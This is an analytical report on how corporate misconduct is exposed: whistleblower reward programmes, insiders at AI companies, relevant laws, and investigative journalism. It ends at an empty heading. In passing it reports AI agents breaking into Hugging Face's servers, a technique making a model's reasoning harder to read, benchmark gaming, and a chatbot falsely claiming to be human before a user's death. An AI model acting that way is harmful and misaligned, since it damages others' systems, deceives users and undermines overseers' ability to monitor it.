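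Still, the healthcare share is based on only 17 cases, so its 95% range is wide, from about 22% to 64%. If the economists had credited two of the seven employee cases to someone else, the difference would no longer have been convincing. The employees in those seven cases were also not all seeking a reward. The HealthSouth vice president was apparently trying to limit his own legal liability, and the doctors who exposed the medical group PhyCor wanted better working conditions. One executive seems to have been the whistleblower in two of the other cases.

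People might invent claims to get paid. Dyck and colleagues measured the share of shareholder suits that judges dismissed or companies settled cheaply. In healthcare it was 37% by the draft's stated percentage or 43% by its counts, compared with 58% elsewhere. This is only indirect reassurance, because it measures weak suits by shareholders, not weak claims by whistleblowers.

Dey and colleagues had a better test, using 5,138 qui tam suits filed between 1994 and 2012. Appeals court decisions in 1994, 2002 and 2007 raised what a whistleblower could expect to receive in three regions of the United States. The 2007 decision, for example, allowed penalties far larger than the government's losses. The economists compared the change in each affected region with the change in regions where the rules had stayed the same.

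After such a decision, courts received 6.9% more suits. The Department of Justice's investigations became 36.5% longer, the share of suits it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%. This suggests that the new suits were not mostly worthless, since worthless suits should have shortened the average investigation and led companies to settle less often. Suits the department started itself, without a whistleblower, changed much less, so a general increase in enforcement probably does not explain the result. But the rise in the number of suits was modest, and the people whom larger rewards persuaded to come forward were probably already close to doing so.

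Dey and colleagues also estimated what a whistleblower can expect to receive. About 18.5% of suits settled, the average settlement was $3.8 million, and the whistleblower's share was about 20%:

0.185 × $3.8 million × 0.20 ≈ $140,000

That would cover more than 20 years of lost income at $6,500 a year, so a qui tam suit pays on average. But fewer than one suit in five produced a settlement, and successful whistleblowers waited about four years for their money. The rewards of $35 million to $70 million in the older fraud study came after five or ten years. An employee with a mortgage may reasonably care less about the average than about the likely outcome, which is no reward.

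The reward also exists only where the government has lost money, so an employee who discovers a broken safety promise that cost the government nothing cannot bring such a suit.

### How the SEC pays for tips

The SEC runs a separate award programme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Suppose an accountant at a listed company finds that it has misled investors. To qualify for an award, she must send the SEC original information, based on her own knowledge or analysis, before investigators ask her about the subject. If the tip leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC normally posts a notice and she can apply. Staff make a preliminary recommendation, and the Commission issues the final order.

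An SEC whistleblower award is 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. If the SEC collects $10 million, the whistleblower could receive $1 million to $3 million. If it collects nothing, she gets nothing. This happened in September 2025 to a whistleblower whose help had saved investigators significant time. The money comes from a fund financed by lawbreakers' penalties, so investors who lost money do not pay for it.

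The latest award-rule changes that the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes took effect in December 2020. A whistleblower whose largest possible award is unlikely to exceed $5 million now normally gets the full 30%, as our accountant would. The exceptions are whistleblowers who took part in the misconduct, delayed unreasonably, interfered with the company's own reporting system, or gave only limited help. For larger cases the SEC weighs the importance of the information and the whistleblower's assistance, and it may pay more to someone who also reported internally. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards because of delay and four because the whistleblower had been involved in the misconduct or profited from it.

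The SEC received about 27,000 tips that year, but two people sent about 12,000 of them. Only 11% of tips concerned companies' disclosures and finances, the category closest to the frauds in the class-action study. The Commission awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and refused awards to 275, so roughly one claimant in seven succeeded. Dividing 48 by 27,000 would not give the success rate of that year's tips, because most awards were for tips from earlier years.

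SEC whistleblower awards fell sharply in 2025. The previous year's total was $255 million, according to the law firm Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, from the advocacy outlet Whistleblower Network News, reports that the 2025 total was the lowest since 2017 and that the SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025. A few very large awards can swing a yearly total, and one bad quarter may mean little, but potential whistleblowers who read such news may well expect less money.

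The SEC describes its awards without naming the whistleblower or the company, so a case that an employee started can easily look like the agency's own work.

### Whether awards deter fraud and help investigators

A good award programme might reduce the number of frauds that employees expose, because managers who fear a whistleblower may not commit fraud. This effect is difficult to measure because Dodd-Frank applied to every listed US company at almost the same time, which left no unaffected companies for comparison.

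Berger and Lee used earlier state laws to estimate the effect of Dodd-Frank. Some states already paid people who reported fraud involving the state pension fund's investments, so a company was covered by such a law if the fund owned its shares. Dodd-Frank changed less for those companies than for others. Berger and Lee tracked each company's F-score, a measure of how likely its accounts are to be misstated. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, the scores of companies not already covered by a state law fell by up to 22%, more than the scores of those that were. In a dissertation at the University of Chicago, Lee had found that the state laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%.

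Wiedman and Zhu also concluded that the SEC programme discourages aggressive accounting (*Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). The agreement is encouraging, but an F-score is calculated from published accounts, so managers could also lower it by hiding fraud better.

Whistleblowers also seem to help with enforcement. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues combined government records of whistleblower complaints with enforcement cases over false accounts. Of the 1,133 companies that faced such cases between 1978 and 2012, 145 had at least one whistleblower complaint, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. Cases with a complaint ended in higher penalties and longer prison sentences for guilty executives.

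It is less clear how much higher penalties are when a whistleblower is involved. American University's *Benefits of Whistleblower Programs Outweigh Costs* (2014) reported an estimate of $21.27 billion in additional penalties, or 30% of the total, while another draft, summarised by JD Supra, gave just over $16 billion. The researchers adjusted for the number and type of violations, but employees may be more willing to report frauds when they have good evidence, and those frauds would bring heavier penalties anyway. Regulators began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved, although the whole process took ten months longer in the draft that JD Supra describes. Both may be true, since an insider can help investigators start quickly but also give them much more to check.

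### Telling the company first

In the qui tam suits, more than half of the employee whistleblowers had told the company first, although employers often argue that rewards tempt staff to go straight to the government. Dey and colleagues found no significant change in the share who told the company first when the appeals courts raised the rewards. Their 95% range runs from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, which rules out a large shift in either direction.

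Most of those who spoke up internally went to a direct supervisor or to top management, and only 2% to 4% used a hotline. By their account, the company ignored the problem in 60% of cases, tried to cover it up in 10% and opened an investigation in 6%. But these are employees who sued, and an employee whose complaint led to a proper investigation would have had little reason to do so. Soltes's confidential records of confirmed misconduct suggest that companies do act on many reports.

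Soltes tested the hotlines of 250 companies in a later study, which Dey and colleagues cite, and found obstacles to reporting at 20% of them, including wrong phone numbers and broken websites. *Whistleblowers help companies perform better over time*, a David Eccles School of Business summary of Stephen Stubben's research, links openness to internal reports with higher long-run profits. Well-managed companies may be both more open to reports and more profitable, so the link doesn't show that a hotline would improve a badly run company.

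How a company handles an internal complaint can also determine whether anyone outside hears of it. Dey and colleagues cite a small study by Kesselheim and others of qui tam whistleblowers, in which nearly all the insiders had first tried to fix the problem within the company. Few had set out to file a lawsuit, and most went to court only after they saw how their employer responded.

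## Employees of AI companies as a source of exposure

In at least sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026, people inside AI companies anonymously told journalists about problems at those companies. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, compiled the list from published reports. The list does not provide shares like those economists have calculated for fraud, but the AI record does show what employees can reveal, how they do so and what happens to them afterwards.

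### What staff can see

In one of the sixteen cases, insiders reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. According to AIWI, they also said that testers had examined earlier versions of the models, not the released ones, and that under the old six-month schedule some dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months. If so, a test lasting a few days could easily miss them. Customers can't find out how long OpenAI tested a model, or which version it tested, by using the released one.

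Staff may also know what their managers knew. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this from a letter by House Democrats citing the *New York Times*, so it is a third-hand account. If it is accurate, it matters because Hugging Face could work out for itself what the agents had done to its servers but had no way of finding out that anyone at OpenAI had seen the danger coming. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from one of them in August.

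Junior staff can also see serious problems. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former annotation workers at xAI, who label and rate data for the company's models, reported that its chatbot Grok had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. They could report what the model had produced even though they probably knew little about the company's safety strategy.

A dispute over a Chinese model shows how an insider can describe intent, which outsiders can't measure. Because Huawei had openly released its Pangu Pro MoE model, the research group HonestAGI could compare its parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, with those of a model from Alibaba. It found a correlation of 0.927. Comparisons of similar models rarely exceed 0.7, according to AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16*, a newsletter from July 2025. Huawei acknowledged referring to open-source work, which it described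 as common practice. But a self-described Huawei employee alleged on the code-sharing site GitHub that one team had repeatedly taken competitors' trained models and used "dirty data" to hide where they came from.

### The cases AIWI collected

AIWI searched for cases of whistleblowing at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. It has so far published 22 that concern AI safety or the frontier AI companies, six with named whistleblowers and sixteen with anonymous ones.

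The named cases go back to 2018, and some have little to do with frontier models. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, and Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents about the harm that Facebook's products caused. Jack Poulson resigned from Google over a censored search engine it was secretly building for China. Timnit Gebru lost her job there after executives blocked her research on the risks of language models. Shane Jones told the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures. The sixth case involves Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the other signatories of the *Right to Warn* letter.

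The anonymous cases are more recent and more closely tied to AI developers. Six concern OpenAI, five concern xAI, and the other five concern Anthropic and Meta. Insiders alleged that xAI had only two or three people working on safety for most of 2025, and that Meta had submitted a specially tuned version of a model to public benchmarks. They also revealed a 200-page Meta document, approved by the company's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist, that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. After the story about the document appeared, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation.

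Not all of these cases involve safety-relevant misconduct. In one, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a contract. The engineers' unease about this dispute is not evidence that Anthropic did anything wrong. Another case concerns Stargate, an infrastructure project that OpenAI helped announce as a $500 billion investment. Six months later, it had completed no data centre deals. That may embarrass the people who announced it, but it has little bearing on harm from an AI system. Shortening a safety test is misconduct only if the company had promised a longer one or misdescribed what it did.

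The xAI case looks most like a violation of the law, because US companies must report child sexual abuse material that they find on their services. AIWI notes that xAI filed no such reports in 2024, while other AI companies filed 67,000 that involved AI. But the 2024 total doesn't show what xAI did about the material that its workers described in 2025.

All sixteen anonymous cases AIWI found became public through journalists. This is partly because AIWI used only public information, so it could not have found an anonymous report held in a regulator's files. AIWI also says that anonymous reporting is now far outpacing public disclosure. That is plausible, since it found sixteen anonymous cases in a single year and only six named ones since 2018. However, AIWI is still adding cases, and some of the named cases involve companies outside frontier AI.

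The collection cannot show what share of exposures come from employees, because AIWI searched for whistleblowers and every case therefore includes one. It leaves out any cases that outside researchers, regulators or journalists exposed without a whistleblower, however many there were. To measure the share, researchers would have to list cases of misconduct first and then find out who revealed each one, as Dyck and colleagues did with shareholder suits.

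Selection also affects AIWI's claim that all six named cases had an impact on the company, because AIWI counts public scrutiny as impact and a case without it would have been hard to find. OpenAI's six anonymous cases may reflect worse conduct, but they could equally reflect a staff more willing to talk or more reporters assigned to the company.

### Money, contracts and leak investigations

In the spring of 2024 Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign the exit agreement, which would have banned him from criticizing the company for life. He risked losing about $2 million in shares he had already earned, 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote about his decision on the forum LessWrong. In May the news site Vox obtained and published the agreements, as Whistleblower Network News recounts, and OpenAI then backed down.

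This is a clear case of an employee exposing a hidden practice through a news outlet. It also shows how well the agreements had worked until then. According to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, they bound more than 500 former employees. Some of those people must have disliked the terms, yet the public learned of them only when someone risked his shares to speak.

Employees who remain can still lose money if a disclosure lowers the value of their shares. OpenAI's stock-based pay was $4.4 billion in 2024, or 119% of its revenue, according to figures from the tech publication *The Information* cited in AIWI's newsletter.

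Employees of a frontier AI company can easily find evidence, but the company can also easily identify who took it. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that nearly all its internal communication ran on the chat service Slack and that he received perhaps ten emails while there. OpenAI's leak-tracing tool, a custom version of ChatGPT, compared such messages with news articles. If only eight people have read a memo, one quotation from it may put all eight under suspicion. A reporter can protect a source by paraphrasing or waiting to publish, though both weaken the story.

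The small number of frontier AI companies should further deter leaks, because an engineer with a reputation for leaking has few other places to do the same work. But these companies also compete fiercely for staff. In 2025 the head of Apple's foundation models team left for Meta, reportedly for tens of millions of dollars a year, and someone with such skills may not be out of work for long. The later careers of the six named whistleblowers don't show what happens to an ordinary engineer who leaks and is caught. Three founded organisations, and Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed.

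### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, a few weeks after the exit agreements became public, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Their complaint that the law protected reports of crimes but not of lawful dangers led to four requests. In the text that VentureBeat reprinted, they asked companies to:

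- stop using or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from punishing staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate is important and that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

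The signatories described no specific hidden incident, so the letter exposed very little in the sense used here. Its effect was on the rules. AIWI credits it with influencing California's SB 53, but elsewhere concedes that nobody knows how direct the link was.

### What company policies promise

In January 2026 OpenAI published a revised Raising Concerns Policy, which covers concerns about AI safety, the law and company rules, and forbids retaliation. The policy also confirms that employees may go to government agencies, and names the SEC, the California Attorney General and two agencies that deal with labour disputes and discrimination (OpenAI, 2026). Staff who don't want to approach a manager can use the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that has operated since April 2024.

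OpenAI's announcement grants part of what *Right to Warn* asked for. An employee can report anonymously and can go to a regulator. However, the company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and only "certain issues" may reach the board's audit committee. The announcement names no independent organisation outside government to receive reports. It also keeps the ban on revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, so an employee who takes confidential test results to a newspaper after every other channel has failed could still lose her job.

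OpenAI's security team helps handle some employee reports and, according to AIWI's case summary, also built the tool for tracing leaks. OpenAI may keep the two jobs strictly separate, but an employee deciding whether to use the hotline cannot easily check whether it does.

Comparing OpenAI with its competitors is difficult because companies can keep their whistleblowing policies private. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared whistleblowing systems in its summer 2025 index and called on all the companies to publish their policies. OpenAI says that others in the industry draw the same line between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. SB 53 now sets a legal minimum for every large developer, including those that keep their policies private. They must give safety staff an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports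 a concern, and brief their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

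OpenAI told reporters that three safety researchers it had fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later, it called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI has not published its evidence.

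The trigger seems to have been an article in *The Information* on 1 September about a technique in GPT-6 Astra that reportedly makes the model's reasoning harder to read. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's security team then called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on the messaging app Signal. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, some of them in disappearing messages.

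In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to *The Information* and say they don't know who did. They say the article harmed their efforts to get companies to agree to limit models that humans cannot monitor. Balesni says board members and senior executives knew he was pursuing such an agreement, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

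Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department did not remove it. She later opened a sensitive email by accident, and she says she told the executive within minutes.

The two accounts conflict most directly over METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with the evaluator. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR in its comments to Forlini (2026) for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Without a written reason, an outsider can't tell whose account is right.

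OpenAI's position has some merit, since most companies would investigate staff who discussed unreleased designs with an outsider in disappearing messages, if that is what happened. But part of the dispute may be about what counted as sensitive. The researchers concede that OpenAI was still writing its rules on outside contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and they say they followed the norms of the time. So an employee could have shared something in good faith that the company later decided was sensitive.

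Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch, who support AI whistleblowers, are much more critical. In their *Fortune* commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), they accuse OpenAI of policing its safety staff instead of its own behaviour. They point out that only two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord on safety that committed the company to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The timing does look bad, but the commentary is advocacy and gives little weight to the possibility that the three dismissed employees shared more than their work with evaluators required.

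Twenty House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI what they had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. The researchers say they disclosed nothing confidential to anyone outside the company, which fits poorly with that label. If they are telling the truth, OpenAI dismissed three people without discovering the real source of the leak. Colleagues could reasonably conclude that talking often to outside safety groups puts them at risk, even if they never leak anything. The researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, but Mills still found sources for the November story on unreleased models.

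Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI were just as hard to judge. In April 2024 the company fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in her dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), also an advocacy piece, argues that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. OpenAI would have nearly as much trouble convincing sceptics that its stated reasons were the real ones.

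### What the law protects

Three sets of rules matter most for employees of frontier AI companies, and one of them is still only a bill.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the EU AI Act since August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025; still a proposal in August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, trainees and job applicants | Employees and contractors, including former ones |
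| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and certain other EU laws | Violations of federal law, security vulnerabilities, and specific threats to public health and safety |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company | The company, the authorities and, under some conditions, the public | The company or the government |

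SB 53 partly addresses the problem of proof. Suppose a safety engineer at a California developer tells the attorney general that her company has ignored its own framework, and the company fires her. In court she has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. The law also forbids developers from using contracts to stop such reports.

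The statute would be much less useful to most of the people in AIWI's collection. The annotation workers at xAI were probably not responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, and what they saw, however serious, was not a catastrophe as the statute defines it. California's general whistleblower law protects a much wider range of employees, but only when they report something they reasonably believe is illegal, and again only if they report it to the authorities or within the company. Neither law lists journalists as recipients, and all sixteen anonymous cases came out through journalists.

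Korbak and Balesni would probably have counted as covered employees under SB 53, but the law does not name METR or Redwood Research as recipients of protected reports, and neither man says he was reporting a violation or a specific danger when he spoke to them. A whistleblower law does little for employees who discuss risks with outside experts as part of their ordinary work. A proposal in the *Liberty University Law Review*, summarised in AIWI's newsletter, would extend protection to outside auditors and to reports of critical harm even where no law forbids the conduct. It would not settle how freely employees and outside experts may talk to each other.

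European law gives more protection to employees who go to the press. An engineer in Paris who finds a breach of the AI Act can report it inside the company or go straight to the authorities, and the AI Office runs an anonymous channel for such reports. If the authorities do nothing within three months of her report, or six in some cases, she can go public and keep her protection. She can also go public at once if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that the authorities would expose her to retaliation or are unlikely to deal with the breach. But most staff of the leading developers work in the United States, and a researcher in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on these rules if her employer dismissed her.

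The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of the gaps in American law. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with support from both parties. It would protect reports of serious dangers whether or not the conduct was illegal, as the *Right to Warn* signatories had asked. It would also protect complaints made inside the company. About 75% of the people who received SEC awards in fiscal 2021 had first raised their concerns internally. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back, double back pay, compensation and legal costs.

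Double back pay is small compared with the equity a senior researcher may hold, and the bill includes no punitive damages. Like SB 53, the bill does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

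## How journalists expose misconduct

Journalists expose some misconduct by reading public records, analysing data or running their own tests. They also publish what insiders give them. A company that scares its staff into silence can prevent many stories that rely on insiders, but it has much less control over what journalists find themselves.

*How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2007) describes how Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the *San Francisco Chronicle*, found a story himself in the mid-1990s. He noticed an odd advertisement for specialised computer equipment at liquidation prices that gave only a phone number. He called it and reached a Silicon Valley company that was quietly selling off a line of business while publicly claiming strong performance.

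Reporters can also build on other people's analysis. In 2005 Erik Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, published evidence that many companies had backdated stock options, pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower, which made the options more valuable. The *Wall Street Journal* based a Pulitzer Prize-winning series on his study, according to his college (Tippie College of Business, 2021).

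Shareholders' lawyers seem to have followed the *Journal*'s lead in choosing which companies to sue. *Does Media Coverage Cause Meritorious Shareholder Litigation?* (2021) finds that companies the *Journal* had not named were less likely to face a lawsuit than those it had, even though their option grants looked about as suspicious and anyone could have analyzed them. The *Journal* may have had better evidence against the companies it named, which would explain part of the gap.

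Public records can also reveal some misconduct at AI developers. The Midas Project needed only OpenAI's published documents to argue that the company had skipped the risk tiers its own framework required. But no public record shows how a company tests a model it hasn't released, and companies can remove evidence from the records that do exist. Meta's staff, for example, worked out which search terms Japanese regulators were using in the company's public ad library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads that came up, so that such ads would be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

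Meta replied that this wasn't misleading, since it had also removed the ads from its platforms. That is a fair point about those ads, but a reporter who used the library to estimate how common scams were would have got too low a number. Reuters learned of the practice from internal documents. Its articles, which won two of its reporters a prize, appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

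### How often reporters get there first

*The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (Miller, 2006) examined 263 cases of accounting fraud that the SEC confirmed between 1987 and 2002. Miller searched an archive of nearly 8,000 publications for articles published before the SEC or the company announced anything. He found them in 75 cases, or 29%. Most of these articles repeated allegations that analysts, auditors or lawsuits had already made. In just over 10% of the 263 cases, a reporter had produced original information.

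A company's share price fell by 12.6% on average when an article contained new information, but hardly moved when the article repeated old allegations.

Miller's figure for original reporting is close to the one in the class-action study by Dyck and colleagues, which credited the media with 20 of its 216 frauds, or about 9%, if we include the cases that companies revealed themselves. But the two studies differ in what they credit to journalists. Miller's original stories relied largely on non-public sources, so they include some that began with an insider. Greenberg said that his reporting sometimes meant finding disclosures in company filings and sometimes interviewing former employees, competitors and suppliers. Dyck and colleagues, by contrast, did not credit the media if the article mentioned a source for the information. Neither study therefore measures how often journalists publish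 information from insiders, which is their more important role in exposing misconduct at AI developers.

Miller started from cases in which the SEC had acted, so his sample omits any true story that the SEC ignored. Some frauds may also be in the sample because press coverage led the SEC to them. CJR cites an SEC official who said in the early 1990s that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press. Nobody counted the false alarms. Seventy-five early stories in 16 years is about five a year, in a country with more than 5,000 listed companies. We can't say whether that is a good record without knowing how many of those companies were cheating.

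### Which outlets, and what reporters gain

The press exposed only a minority of the large frauds, and a few famous outlets exposed most of those. In the class-action sample, daily papers exposed 11 cases, ten of them in the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*. Magazines exposed six, five of them in *Business Week* or *Fortune*.

Miller's list is more varied. Business publications supplied 29 of his 75 early stories, local papers 23, wire services 14 and trade publications 7. The *Journal* and its sister news service led with 14, followed by the *Chronicle* with six, five of them by Greenberg. The two lists conflict less than they seem to, because Miller's sample wasn't limited to large companies and his 75 stories include those that repeated a lawsuit or an analyst's report. A local paper can easily be the first to report a lawsuit filed nearby.

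Dyck and colleagues offer three explanations for why famous outlets dominate. Perhaps only a respected paper has the credibility to accuse a large company, only a rich one can afford to lose the company's advertising, or insiders take their secrets to the most prestigious outlets. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, though according to Talking Biz News' *Harvard prof*, Miller found no sign that advertising influenced coverage of the companies that broke the rules.

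The third explanation matters most for AI developers. If insiders choose which outlet to take a story to, the number of cases a newspaper exposes partly reflects how much insiders trust it. A new outlet with equally good reporters might then expose far fewer cases.

Dyck and colleagues studied what reporters gain from such a story by comparing the careers of 17 who had broken one with those of 154 others who had held the same kind of position at the same publication at the same time. Someone with journalism expertise classified each career move as a promotion, a demotion or neither.

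| Career change | Reporters who exposed a fraud | Matched colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted within one year | 18% | 10% |
| Demoted within one year | 0% | 12% |
| Promoted within three years | 24% | 22% |
| Demoted within three years | 6% | 26% |

After three years the two groups had almost the same chance of promotion, but none of the 17 reporters with a scoop was demoted in the first year, compared with 12% of their colleagues. A scoop therefore seems to do more to prevent demotion than to win promotion, though even that is uncertain with only 17 people. If their true risk had also been 12%, there would still have been about a one in nine chance that none of them was demoted. Reporters who break big stories were probably also better than average to begin with.

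Whistleblowing employees in the same study faced far worse odds. Three-quarters of the journalists' stories carried a byline, while many of the employees hid their names. The two groups work together partly because the reporter can take public credit for information that the employee would lose her job for revealing.

### From a leaked document to a published story

In August 2025, Horwitz first reported Meta's chatbot rules on children. His story is a good example of how a reporter makes an insider's information public, although the public does not know how he obtained the rules.

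An employee may contact a reporter who covers her company, or the reporter may write to dozens of former staff hoping that one replies. The reporter and his source should agree on how he may describe her before she sends him anything, because she has little control over what he does with it afterwards.

Reporters have to protect their sources, which limits what they can tell readers. Reuters described Meta's chatbot rules only as a document it had seen. For its later series on Meta's advertising, it said that the documents came from multiple sources and that staff in departments including finance, legal, public policy and safety had written them. That description fits so many people that it would do little to help a leak investigator identify the sources.

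The reporter must then establish that the document is genuine and that it means what it appears to mean, since a real memo may be a rejected proposal or an early draft. Meta confirmed that the chatbot rules were authentic. Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Horwitz that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on keeping users engaged.

A reporter can sometimes directly test a document's claims about the outside world. One Meta employee had been circulating reports on the advertiser deemed the week's "Scammiest Scammer." Reuters looked up five accounts from one of these reports and found two still active more than six months later.

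The company then gets a chance to reply, and the questions alone can change its behaviour. Reuters sent Meta questions in early August, and by the time the story appeared on 14 August, Meta had deleted the passages in its rules that allowed chatbots to flirt with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that the company's lawyers and chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta did not change some other passages that Reuters had asked about, and it declined to share the revised rules, so outsiders could not check the correction.

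Lawyers usually read a sensitive story before it runs. Under American libel law, a public figure who sues has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Good notes on what the reporter checked and how the company replied are therefore a strong defence. But even a case that the outlet expects to win costs money. In November 2025, GIJN, a global network of investigative journalists, brought together 100 reporters, editors and technical experts to discuss coverage of technology companies. The challenges they listed included the legal risk of facing rich companies.

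After publication, officials may take over. On 15 August Senator Josh Hawley told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to preserve all relevant records and produce documents for Congress (Hawley (2025)). A letter from Senator Edward Markey's office also cited the story. Markey had already written to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in September 2023, but without a copy of the rules he could ask only general questions.

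The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers, which a reporter could discover by talking to the chatbots. Testing could not show whether the behaviour was a fault or a policy, but the leaked rules did. They are also the reason to suspect misconduct in the strict sense, because Meta said that its policies prohibited such content.

On the same day, Reuters published a second story that did not depend only on insiders. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had declined after a stroke, died from a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was a real woman and had given him an address. His family provided the chat transcripts, and the leaked rules contained no restriction on chatbots claiming to be human. Meta declined to comment on his death and said nothing about changing the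 rules on this point. It kept the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults.

### A reporter tests Meta's claims

Horwitz's later series on scam advertising concerns Meta's ad business more than its AI models, but it is an unusually good example of both finding misconduct and carrying evidence of it to the public. The internal documents included an estimate that Meta would earn about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from ads for scams and banned goods. Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" and that the estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He declined to provide a better figure. The estimate may be too high, but only Meta could show by how much.

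Horwitz supplemented the documents with his own test of Meta's advertising system. He approached agencies that resell access to it, told them he did not intend to follow Meta's rules, and showed them an ad of the kind used in investment scams. None refused. He had cleared the wording and images with lawyers to avoid committing a crime. His ads began running within 20 minutes and drew more than 100 clicks and three dozen inquiries in four days. He told everyone who replied that he was a reporter and that the promised returns were too good to be true.

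The test doesn't show how common scam ads are, but anybody could repeat it, and Meta could not dismiss it as a selective reading of old memos. In response to the series, two senators urged the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, citing the reporting. Meta strongly disagreed with the allegations.

### The *New Yorker* on Sam Altman

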